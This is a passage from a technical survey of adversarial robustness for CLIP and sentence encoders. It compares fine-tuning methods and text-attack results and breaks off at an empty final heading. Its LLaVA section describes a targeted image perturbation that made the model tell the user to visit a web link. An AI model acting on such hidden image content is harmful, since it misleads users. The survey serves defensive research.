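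Kim and colleagues test the encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its embeddings. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report robust accuracy comparable to that of strong supervised adversarial training, along with higher accuracy on clean images and better resistance to types of attack not used in training. The classifier can be trained on clean or attacked images, but using attacked images brings labels back into the adversarial training, so those results are weaker evidence about the encoder alone.

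### Later label-free methods

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (ACL, 2020) keeps the contrastive loss but attacks both views of an image. Its main version adds the loss between two attacked views to the ordinary loss between two clean ones.

*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2022), or DeACL, splits training into two stages. As Schlarmann and colleagues describe it, the first stage trains the encoder on clean images only, and the second applies adversarial training based on cosine similarity. The clean encoder supplies a fixed target, so the second stage doesn't have to learn what images mean and how to resist attacks at the same time. The fixed target also guards against collapse without comparing images with each other. Gowal and colleagues (2020) adapt BYOL, a training method that matches views of the same image without contrasting them with other images.

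### From a stable embedding to a robust task

Label-free training assumes that a more stable embedding will protect tasks that nobody has specified yet. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, prove a bound that supports this assumption by relating a task's loss under attack to its clean loss and the stability of the embedding. A simple version takes one line. Let h be the system built on the encoder f, and let K be the most that its loss ℓ can change when the embedding moves by one unit. Then

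$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(h(f(x+\delta)),y\big)\;\le\;\ell\big(h(f(x)),y\big)+K\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2$$

The last maximum doesn't depend on the task or the label y, so a developer can reduce it before knowing either.

For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, K is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the classifier's weights. If that norm is 1, the loss on the clean image is 0.1 and no attack moves the embedding by more than 0.4, then the loss under attack is at most 0.67. At any loss below 0.69, the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classifier still gets the image right.

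The bound is much less useful for a language model attached to the encoder, because K may be enormous. Applying the bound also requires the true worst-case movement, for which PGD gives only a lower bound. The bound does explain why stability can carry over from one task to another.

### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Adversarial training from scratch on CLIP's 400 million image–text pairs would take a great deal of computation. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, instead fine-tuned the existing image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. Their method, TeCoA, uses class labels. It treats the cosine similarities between an image and the K label texts as class scores and minimises

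$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}$$

where z is the attacked image and t_y the text for the correct label. PGD approximates the maximum at each update.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two problems with reusing the encoder in other systems. The loss protects only the embedding's similarities to the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so fine-tuning can distort its similarities to other texts. The loss also doesn't account for the embedding's length, which affects LLaVA and OpenFlamingo because they use the raw vector.

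Their alternative, FARE, has no labels or texts in its loss. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

This loss is a worst-case sensitivity penalty anchored to the original CLIP embedding. Because the clean image is within the perturbation budget, a low loss also keeps its new embedding close to the original one. A system built on the original CLIP can then use the new encoder without retraining.

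FARE's Theorem 3.1 is the earlier inequality that uses the distance between two embeddings to bound the change in cosine similarity. Applied to the original and fine-tuned embeddings of a clean image, it limits how much fine-tuning can disturb zero-shot classification. The guarantee covers only small movements. If the embedding moves by some fraction of its length, the gap between two labels' similarities can shrink by up to four times that fraction. An image whose correct label leads by 0.1 is guaranteed to keep that label only if the embedding moves by less than 2.5% of its length. Leads in CLIP are often small, since even the correct label typically has a similarity of only about 0.3. The theorem is a good reason to use the training objective, but most of the evidence for FARE has to come from testing it against attacks.

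Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this used about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. That is plausible, because two passes cover about 2.6 million images, or 28 million if each image is counted once per attack step and once for the weight update, while CLIP's original training processed 12.8 billion.

### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

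To test whether an adversarially trained encoder could be reused, Schlarmann and colleagues swapped it into LLaVA and changed nothing else. They averaged the scores from two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks. The average isn't a percentage, because captioning scores can exceed 100. They attacked the images with 100 steps of AutoAttack's improved version of PGD, run against several correct captions or answers, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed.

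| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The attack went through the language model and was designed to make its answers wrong, whereas FARE's training did not involve the language model. The rise in the score under attack from 1.0 to 26.3 is therefore good evidence that a stable embedding protects tasks it was not trained on. The protection is partial, because the attack still removed about 60% of the clean score.

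FARE trained at 4/255 lost 11.2 points on clean images and TeCoA lost 21.0. Much of the difference probably comes from using each encoder as a direct replacement. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the layers that connect the encoder to the language model could fix TeCoA's problem with embedding length. On VQAv2, a question-answering task, TeCoA did slightly better under attack (31.7 against 30.5 at 4/255).

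FARE's scores on clean images also fell unevenly, by 8% on VQAv2 but by 26% on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. The attacks may exploit the same fine patterns that a model needs to read text.

With the original CLIP, a targeted attack at 4/255 on an image of a busy street made LLaVA tell the user to visit a web link. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA described the street normally. Encoders trained at 2/255 did not fully resist such attacks.

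Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) later repeated the LLaVA tests in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. FARE averaged 65.9 on clean images and 26.3 under attack, almost the same as the original figures. They used FARE's public weights for the large CLIP encoder in LLaVA, so the agreement confirms the measurement but not the training procedure.

### Captions in place of labels

Waseda and colleagues also proposed a successor to FARE. They first measured how different attacks affect the original CLIP, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the attacked picture and each item.

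| Attack objective | Clean picture | Label text | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Away from the label (as in TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Away from the clean embedding (as in FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Away from the clean embedding and the caption | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

An attack on the label lowers the similarity to the label most, but leaves more of the rest of the description intact. Waseda and colleagues therefore use captions of about 50 words, written by a vision-language model, that mention the setting and the properties of objects. Their method, QT-AFT, minimises the following loss on attacked images:

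$$\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_0(x_i)\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}$$

The first term is FARE's loss. The second trains the encoder to match each attacked image with its own caption t_i among the captions in the batch, with λ = 10. PGD computes the attacks by maximising the same total.

The experiments used a mid-sized CLIP encoder, fine-tuned on ImageNet with adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255, and tested zero-shot classification on 1,000 images from each of 16 other datasets. The version of AutoAttack used only the cross-entropy and DLR losses, so it may have lacked the gradient-free search. The table also includes PMG-AFT (2024), which extends TeCoA by keeping the class scores close to the original CLIP's. The last column leaves out PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes.

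| Fine-tuning | Clean | Robust at 4/255 | Robust, without PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.1% | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% |

PCAM distorts the averages. FARE scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, as would happen if the encoder gave nearly every slide the same label, which would make it stable but useless as a classifier. Without PCAM, FARE's robust accuracy falls below TeCoA's, although it keeps its lead of about seven points on clean images. QT-AFT stays ahead of both.

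On ImageNet, TeCoA was much more robust than FARE (32.8% against 20.0%). Class labels help most with the classes used in training, and the advantage shrinks or disappears on other datasets.

QT-AFT's lead over FARE depends on the attack. It was 3.4 points under AutoAttack, 4.6 under ten-step PGD on the full test sets, and 1.8 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. With a larger CLIP encoder, QT-AFT's robust accuracy was 24.7%, below FARE's 25.5%, but this too depends on the PCAM dataset. Without it, QT-AFT leads by 0.8 points. QT-AFT's clean accuracy with the larger encoder was 57.2%, compared with 54.5% for FARE and 46.2% for TeCoA.

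Replacing the captions with class labels in QT-AFT's loss lowered robust accuracy from 25.8% to 23.3%, so the captions appear to account for most of the improvement over FARE. Waseda and colleagues also conclude that adjectives and adverbs matter, since removing them cut robust accuracy to 24.3%. However, captions reduced to nouns alone scored 25.6%. Changing λ from 10 to 15 lowered the score to 24.4%, about as much as removing adjectives and adverbs did, so differences of a point or so between types of caption are too small to interpret with confidence.

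Writing the captions took two GPUs about ten days, whereas fine-tuning the mid-sized encoder took one GPU ten hours. A smaller captioning model wrote the captions in three days on a single GPU, and robust accuracy was nearly the same (25.5%).

### Fine-tuning on web images

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, changed both the training images and the texts. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image–text pairs from the web, similar to CLIP's original training data. It attacks a whole batch of images at once to raise CLIP's contrastive loss, then trains the image encoder to match each attacked image with its text. The text encoder stays frozen because training it too lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

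The full version adds two penalties. The first keeps the attacked image's embedding close to the clean image's embedding and to the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked image. The second penalises the corresponding changes in the image's match probabilities across the texts in the batch.

Xing and colleagues trained every method at 1/255 on a smaller CLIP encoder than the one in the QT-AFT experiments and averaged the results over 14 datasets. All robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack. TGA-ZSR (2024) is similar to TeCoA but also trains the encoder to attend to the parts of an image that match the label.

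| Fine-tuning at 1/255 | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 62.03% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 3.42% | 0.14% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 16.57% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 17.00% | 2.26% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27% | 34.94% | 19.01% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% | 20.35% | 3.98% |

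Under attacks at the training budget, the full version of AdvFLYP was 3.9 points more accurate than PMG-AFT, and it also did better on clean images. Its clean accuracy was 6.2 points lower than the original CLIP's. FARE lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy but was much less robust than TeCoA, whereas the two were close in the 4/255 experiments.

The training settings may explain this difference. Xing and colleagues computed the training attacks with two PGD steps, whereas FARE was originally trained with ten. Two steps may be too few for FARE, because at the start of fine-tuning, the distance that its attack maximises has zero gradient at the clean image. The small perturbation budget also makes the loss depend mostly on how well the encoder preserves the original embedding, which favours clean accuracy. A developer can't rank FARE and TeCoA without fixing the budget, the number of attack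 steps and the task.

Further experiments by Xing and colleagues help separate the causes of AdvFLYP's gain. A contrastive loss on ImageNet with the usual label texts gave 31.23% under AutoAttack at 1/255, slightly less than TeCoA, so the contrastive loss alone doesn't help. TeCoA with both penalties reached 33.88%. Training on ImageNet images with generated captions and both penalties reached 36.93%, and web pairs reached 37.74%. Of the roughly four-point gain over TeCoA with both penalties, about three points therefore came from richer texts, which agrees with the QT-AFT result, and less than one came from web images.

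In an ablation of the penalties, adding only the embedding penalty to AdvFLYP barely changed robust accuracy, from 34.94% to 35.01%, but raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%. The penalty on match probabilities raised robust accuracy to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. When training already includes attacked images, penalizing embedding movement may therefore do more to preserve CLIP's knowledge than to protect class decisions.

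Average clean accuracy hides large losses on some kinds of images. With TeCoA, clean accuracy fell from 96.4% to 91.5% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, but from 83.8% to 55.8% on Food101, which requires distinguishing dishes. PMG-AFT slightly improved accuracy on clean images from ImageNet, which it was trained on, but lowered it from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. The full version of AdvFLYP did little better on ImageNet-A, at 13.3%.

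Most of the accuracy loss in the robust encoders comes from training on attacked images rather than from fine-tuning itself. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean ImageNet images, its average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Fine-tuning on the same amount of web data left accuracy unchanged.

### Several descriptions for each class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that training attacks can be specific to the wording of a label. They attacked pictures from six animal classes to lower each picture's similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and succeeded for every picture. But the attack also lowered the average match with fuller descriptions of the class for only 64.8% of the pictures, and it lowered a score that compares parts of the picture with those descriptions for only 28.6%.

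Their method, SAFT, has a language model write descriptions of each class and keeps the five closest to the class name in CLIP's text embedding. The attack lowers the image's average similarity to the five, and fine-tuning raises it again. This is less of a change than "five descriptions" suggests. Since the text embeddings are fixed, the average of five cosine similarities equals the product of the normalised image embedding with one averaged text vector:

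$$\frac15\sum_{m=1}^{5}u\cdot t_m=u\cdot\Big(\frac15\sum_{m=1}^{5}t_m\Big)$$

Here u is the image embedding and the t_m are the text embeddings, all scaled to length one. The attack therefore has a better-placed target than a single template would provide, but still only one per class. An attack that had to lower all five similarities separately would be a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with perturbations of 1/255, using a loss based on TGA-ZSR's. Averaged over 15 other datasets, SAFT's robust accuracy was 3.85 points higher than TGA-ZSR's under 100-step PGD but only 1.17 points higher under AutoAttack (30.06% against 28.89%). After fine-tuning on the full ImageNet, PMG-AFT had the highest robust accuracy, but SAFT's clean accuracy was more than eight points higher.

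The published comparison understates how much clean accuracy SAFT loses, because its "CLIP" baseline had been fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. That baseline scored 47.1% on Food101, while Xing and colleagues measured 83.8% for the original encoder of the same size. SAFT scored 58.7%, which is above the baseline but 25 points below the original. On the 13 datasets the two papers share, SAFT's average clean accuracy is about nine points below the original CLIP's.

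The robust accuracy figures may also be too high. TGA-ZSR, whose loss SAFT uses, scored 37.93% under ten-step PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack in tests by Xing and colleagues. Waseda and colleagues found a similar gap at 4/255, with 15.8% under PGD and 0.2% under Carlini–Wagner. Gaps this large are typical of gradient masking. Both groups trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, so their results don't directly contradict the 28.89% from Tiny ImageNet, but an independent attack on SAFT's own weights would be valuable.

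SAFT's reported accuracy under PGD on the larger CLIP encoder is implausible because it exactly equals the clean accuracy on three datasets, including 95.64% on STL-10. Either the attack did not change accuracy on any of them, or the table repeats the clean values. This makes SAFT's reported ten-point lead over FARE on that encoder unreliable.

### Larger budgets and a different norm

Robustness falls quickly when attacks exceed the training budget. The full version of AdvFLYP, trained at 1/255, kept 37.74% at that budget, 20.35% at twice the budget and 3.98% at four times. FARE fell from 20.97% to 0.14% over the same range. Training at 4/255 clearly works better against attacks of that size, since the encoders in the QT-AFT experiments kept 22% to 26% there. The comparison is inexact because the encoders and datasets differ.

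A moderate mismatch between training and attack budgets does less damage. In LLaVA, FARE trained at 2/255 scored 20.1 against attacks at 4/255, compared with 26.3 for FARE trained at 4/255, but the 2/255 version scored 6.1 points higher on clean images. The smaller training budget may be sensible for a system that mostly handles ordinary images, though not if targeted attacks are the main concern.

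Waseda and colleagues also tested their ℓ∞-trained encoders against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, or about 0.5. FARE's average accuracy fell only from 50.3% to 43.6%, and QT-AFT's from 50.9% to 44.1%. At first sight, robustness seems to transfer very well between norms.

The ℓ2 test was much milder, however. The encoders take images of 224×224 pixels, which have 150,528 colour values. Changing each value by 4/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6.1, twelve times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by only a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels and exceed 4/255 there, so the test includes some perturbations that the training never covered. But it doesn't establish how the encoders would handle ℓ2 attacks of comparable strength. A budget several times larger would be more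 informative.

### Movement of the embedding under attack

Almost all the robust accuracies for CLIP come from attacks on class decisions, which can move the embedding much less than is possible. On the original CLIP, the attack on the label reduced the cosine similarity between the embedding and its clean value to 0.597, while the attack on the embedding reduced it to 0.271. The second attack would do more harm to a search engine that compares images with one another, and accuracy on labelled images would not measure the difference.

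Xing and colleagues directly measured how far an attack moves the embeddings of fine-tuned encoders. On 256 attacked ImageNet pictures, the angle between the clean and attacked embeddings averaged 34 degrees in the original CLIP, 6.8 degrees after AdvFLYP and 5.6 degrees with both penalties. Fine-tuning therefore stabilised the embedding as well as the class decisions. If the attack maximised classification loss, as in the paper's accuracy tests, an attack that maximised the angle instead would probably move the embeddings further in all three encoders.

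FARE's theorem cannot guarantee that many images keep their labels even when the embedding rotates by just 5.6 degrees. A rotation of that size moves the embedding by at least 9.8% of its length, nearly four times the 2.5% the theorem allows for an image whose correct label leads by 0.1. Many such images still keep their labels, because the movement changes a label only if it points towards a particular wrong one.

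Retrieval results are also encouraging but limited. Zhang and colleagues tested SAFT on matching pictures with captions under AutoAttack at 1/255. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, it found the right picture for 63.9% of captions, compared with 61.1% for TGA-ZSR. Matching captions depends on more of the embedding than choosing among class names, so this is evidence of wider protection. Given how TGA-ZSR fared in other groups' tests, though, the retrieval scores need the same independent testing under attack as the classification scores.

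An attack can also move embeddings by only a small angle because the encoder has squeezed all its embeddings closer together. A movement of 5.6 degrees matters much more if unrelated images are only 20 degrees apart than if they are 80 degrees apart. The angle an attack produces is hard to interpret without the typical angle between different images for the same encoder.

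## Experiments with text encoders

Adversarial training also makes text encoders harder to attack, but it mostly protects against the kind of edit used in training. After fine-tuning on harmful typos, CLIP's text encoder classified 63.2% of news articles correctly under single-character attacks, up from 44.5%. The encoders behind search engines remain easy to defeat when the attacker can make many edits. In a 2026 comparison, attackers allowed up to 512 edits pushed an irrelevant passage to the top of the results in at least 93% of attempts for every training method tested.

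### Why a typo is not a small shift

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and the network looks up a vector for each one. These vectors form the rows of a matrix X. Many defences use PGD, as in work on images, to train the encoder on X + δ, where δ shifts every token vector slightly. The 2016 gradient penalty for text classifiers also acted on a vector inside the network. But an attacker can usually change only the text, and the smallest possible edit to text changes a whole character.

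If all four words of "The village flooded overnight" are in the tokenizer's vocabulary, X has four rows, and training on X + δ covers small movements of those four vectors. If "flooded" is misspelled as "flpoded", the tokenizer might split it into "fl", "po" and "ded", which gives X six rows and moves "overnight" from fourth place to sixth. Adding δ can't reproduce this change, however large δ is, because it leaves the number of rows the same. Swapping a whole word can also keep the number of rows the same, but the new word's vector is usually much further from the original than the perturbations allowed in training. Training on X + δ may still make the later layers less sensitive in general, but this isn't guaranteed to protect against typos.

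Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how corrupted text affects five families of tokenizers. With 10% of the text corrupted, replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also tested how well the cosine similarities of nine sentence encoders matched human ratings. The encoders kept 87% to 89% of their score on clean text when 10% of the words were missing, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced. But the two noise levels aren't equally severe, because replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words.

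To check the role of the tokenizer, Tao and colleagues gave the same contrastive training to three ordinary encoders and to CANINE, which treats every character as a token. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its score and the others kept 49% to 55%. All four did about equally well when words were missing. These results fit the tokenizer explanation, although CANINE also differs from the other encoders in other ways. The number of changed tokens isn't the only factor, because word edits moved the embedding about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens.

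Discrete edits also require a different kind of search. PGD can't take a small step from one letter to another, but an attacker can still use gradients to choose a swap. HotFlip, an attack from 2018, estimates the effect of replacing a token with vector e_a by one with vector e_b:

$$L(e_b)-L(e_a)\;\approx\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}L$$

The attacker computes the gradient with one backward pass, then ranks the whole vocabulary with one dot product per candidate. The estimate can be poor because e_a and e_b are far apart, so the attacker runs the model on the best candidates and keeps the most harmful one. Other attacks need no gradients. The attacker tries typos, synonyms or words suggested by a language model and checks how the output changes.

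### Contrastive training on shifted token vectors

Rafiei Asl, Blanco and Takabi (2023), in *RobustEmbed*, apply to sentences almost the same method that RoCL applies to images. They build on SimCSE, a contrastive method that passes each sentence through the encoder twice and matches the two embeddings, which differ slightly because of dropout. RobustEmbed adds an attack to each update:

1. Compute a sentence's token vectors twice, with different dropout. Call the results X and X⁺.
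2. Add a little random noise to X and run two gradient searches for the shift that makes the sentence's embedding hardest to match with that of X⁺. One search steps along the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the other steps along the signs of its coordinates. Both stay within an ℓ∞ budget.
3. Take a weighted average of the two shifts as δ. It also lies within the budget.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss below.

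$$\ell(X;\{X^+,X+\delta\})+\gamma\,\ell(X+\delta;\{X^+\})$$

Here ℓ is the contrastive loss from RoCL, computed on the sentence embeddings, and γ is a constant.

*RobustSentEmbed* (Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate shift for each token, which can be larger for tokens to which the loss is more sensitive, and a detection task. In this task, a language model replaces some of the words, the attack shifts the token vectors of the edited sentence, and a second network has to identify the replacements using the original sentence's embedding. The encoder scores better if its embedding records the original words in detail. This might protect meaning, but it could also reduce stability, since an embedding that records every word has to change when a word changes.

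Both papers fine-tuned encoders on seven classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable, and attacked the classifiers with five programs from the public toolkit TextAttack. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded. USCAL (2021) is an earlier method that also combines contrastive and adversarial training.

| Attack | SimCSE | USCAL | RobustEmbed | RobustSentEmbed |
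|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.61% | 56.72% | 37.97% | 37.10% |
| TextBugger | 48.91% | 33.40% | 20.98% | 20.16% |
| PWWS | 60.71% | 46.77% | 29.06% | 28.33% |
| BAE | 70.15% | 53.77% | 34.79% | 34.27% |
| BERTAttack | 75.51% | 58.62% | 39.62% | 38.81% |

RobustEmbed roughly halved the success rate of every attack relative to SimCSE. The attacks included TextBugger, which misspells words as well as replacing them, so training on shifted token vectors gave some protection against typos. RobustSentEmbed did better than RobustEmbed in all 35 combinations of attack and task, but its average lead was below one percentage point for every attack, so the extra components seem to add little.

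Neither method reduced accuracy on clean text. RobustEmbed averaged 77.51 on seven tests of sentence similarity, compared with 76.06 for SimCSE, and was also slightly better on six classification tasks. Its embeddings of unrelated sentences were spread about as widely as those of the other encoders, so its stability doesn't come from placing all embeddings close together.

Another test used five attacks that edited pairs of sentences to move their similarity score away from the human rating. The attacks succeeded 23% to 32% of the time with SimCSE, 8% to 14% with RobustEmbed and 8% to 13% with RobustSentEmbed. This tests the embedding more directly than the classification results do. The introduction of *RobustSentEmbed* reports an improvement from 71.86% to 12.80% on this test, but its table gives 32.23% for SimCSE under the same attack, so the smaller improvement implied by the table is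 probably the correct one.

All five programs searched for edits against each defended model, so these results are better evidence than a test with random noise would be. But each program has fixed limits; TextFooler, for example, accepts only replacements whose word vectors resemble the original's. Rafiei Asl and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack can't use their training algorithm, because the algorithm works on token vectors and the encoder takes raw text. An adaptive attack could instead use gradients on token vectors to choose text edits, as HotFlip already does, or search with more queries, which might succeed where the five programs failed. The results support a claim of resistance to common attack programs, but not to the worst edit an attacker could make.

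### Fine-tuning on harmful typos

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, train CLIP's text encoder on edited text instead of shifted vectors. Their method, LEAF, is a text version of FARE. For each sentence S it minimises

$$\max_{S':\;d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S,S')\le k}\|f(S')-f_0(S)\|_2^2$$

where f is the encoder in training and f₀ a frozen copy of the original. The Levenshtein distance d_Lev counts the characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn S into S′. LEAF trains with k = 1, a single typo.

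The difficulty is finding a harmful typo quickly. A 60-character caption has 121 places for an edit, counting the characters themselves and the gaps around them. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 12,100 possible edits. An earlier attack called Charmer tests all 121 places with one trial character, then tries the whole alphabet in the most promising ones. With 20 such places, it has to encode about 2,100 versions of the caption. The number also varies with the length of the sentence, which makes it awkward to process many sentences at once. LEAF uses a fixed number instead:

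1. Pick 50 random places in the sentence.
2. Put a space in each in turn, encode the 50 results and keep the place where the embedding ends up furthest from the original.
3. Try 50 random characters there and keep the most harmful one.

LEAF's search takes 100 encodings, in two batches, for a sentence of any length. It attacked 128 sentences in 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer with 20 positions. After one pass through the training data, a small CLIP encoder trained with LEAF's search had 59.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 60.2% for one trained with Charmer's. Training therefore doesn't require finding the best edit, just as image encoders can be trained with a short PGD search.

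LEAF also forbids edits that create new English words. It accepts an edit only if the sentence has fewer English words afterward, so "stop" can become "scop" but not "shop". Fine-tuning lowered the large CLIP model's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 72.6% with this rule and to 65.5% without it. Training without the rule moved the embeddings of different class names closer together, which makes pictures harder to classify. The rule reduced accuracy under text attacks from 66.3% to 63.2%, a smaller loss than the 7.1 points it saved on clean pictures.

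For the main test, Abad Rocamora and colleagues sorted news articles from the AG-News dataset into four topics. They represented each topic by a picture and chose the picture whose embedding was closest to the article's. The attack was Charmer with one edit. The table gives results for the large CLIP model, where the robust image encoder is a FARE encoder trained at 2/255.

| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one edit |
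|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

The attack ran separately against each encoder, searched more thoroughly than LEAF's training attack and could create new words. The improvement of almost 19 points is therefore good evidence of real robustness to typos. Making one encoder robust did not protect the other from attack, so a system that accepts both pictures and text needs both encoders to be robust.

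The 63.2% figure is an upper bound, because Charmer tries the whole alphabet at only 20 positions. For a single edit, a tester could try every possibility and get the exact figure, which is never possible with images. With two edits, a 60-character caption has tens of millions of variants.

Training on random typos gave about half of the improvement. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on one random edit per sentence instead of searching for the worst one, accuracy under attack reached 54.4%. A random typo resembles the worst typo more than random pixel noise resembles the worst image perturbation, perhaps because there are only thousands of possible typos and many break up an important word.

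Models with the robust encoders remained vulnerable on other datasets. On short film reviews, one edit reduced the original model's accuracy from 71.2% to 6.8%. With both robust encoders, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.2%, which is still worse than guessing between the two labels. On Yelp reviews, the encoders raised accuracy under attack from 21.0% to 43.8%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked the embedding directly, searching for edits to photo captions that minimised the cosine similarity between the original and edited captions. This time they did not allow edits that introduced new words.

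| Edits to the caption | Original CLIP | LEAF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

A similarity of 0.56 corresponds to an angle of about 56 degrees, and 0.87 to about 30 degrees. LEAF therefore stabilised both the embedding and the classifier's decisions, even against more edits than it used in training, though a single typo can still rotate the embedding by a large angle.

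The protection carried over to image search. The attacker edited a query to bring its embedding closer to that of an unrelated text. After two edits, the original model returned the right picture first for 30.7% of queries, down from 49.1%. With both robust encoders, the rate fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. The robust model's score on clean queries was nearly unchanged, so training probably didn't make the embeddings of different captions too similar, either. None of the tests covered word swaps or attacks that change the picture and the text together, so the evidence for LEAF applies only to typos.

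### Training on random text noise

Random noise takes much less computation than a search. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, leave the language model BERT unchanged and train a small autoencoder on its sentence embeddings. The autoencoder compresses BERT's 768 numbers to 128, which become the new embedding, and a decoder expands them again. Each training sentence comes with a noisy copy in which about 70% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are missing, masked or replaced by synonyms. Let z be BERT's embedding of the clean sentence, and let ẑ and ẑ′ be the decoder's outputs for the clean and noisy versions. The loss is

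$$L_{\mathrm{con}}+\frac{1}{768}\Big(\|\hat z'-z\|_2^2+\|\hat z-z\|_2^2\Big)$$

The contrastive term L_con matches the 128-dimensional embeddings of the two versions. The rest of the loss is a denoising objective, with BERT's clean embedding as the target.

The test checked whether the nearest of 3,000 clean sentences to each noisy sentence was its original. With 90% of the content words masked, CDAE found the original 66% of the time, compared with 16% for the next best encoder, SimCSE. With 90% of them missing, the figures were 47% and 13%. When synonyms replaced the original words, CDAE's lead was smaller, at about 90% to 84%. The encoders performed similarly at low noise levels, and SimCSE scored slightly higher than CDAE on cosine similarity under light masking.

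CDAE's largest gains therefore come at noise levels that remove most of a sentence's content, where it is less clear that an embedding should stay the same. The test also used the kinds of noise CDAE had trained on. SimCSE and the other encoders had not trained on masked or missing words in this way, so part of CDAE's lead was to be expected.

More importantly, the noise was not chosen to cause harm. Suppose a sentence has five content words with four synonyms each, which gives 160 ways to replace two of them. If only one of these makes the search fail, the search still finds the original after 99.4% of random replacements, but an attacker who tries them all can always make it fail. Heydari and colleagues explicitly aim at natural variation rather than attacks, and their results support that narrower claim. They did not test whether the new embeddings work better in other tasks, so the practical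 value of the added stability is unknown.

Noise training can also help against only one kind of noise. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT encoders with the same contrastive loss, but for one of them they replaced half of the matching pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and a copy containing random wrong characters. With 10% of characters wrong, the noise-trained encoder kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other, and its accuracy on clean text fell slightly. The training helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of wrong characters, missing words and keyboard typos reduced sensitivity to character noise just as much and kept the encoder's robustness to missing words.

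Mixed noise is therefore the better choice for an encoder that has to handle ordinary errors, but seven points is a modest gain, and CANINE's 70% suggests that a different tokenizer could help more. The experiment used only random noise, so it doesn't show whether mixed training would protect an encoder from someone searching for the worst edit.

### Robustness across different kinds of attack

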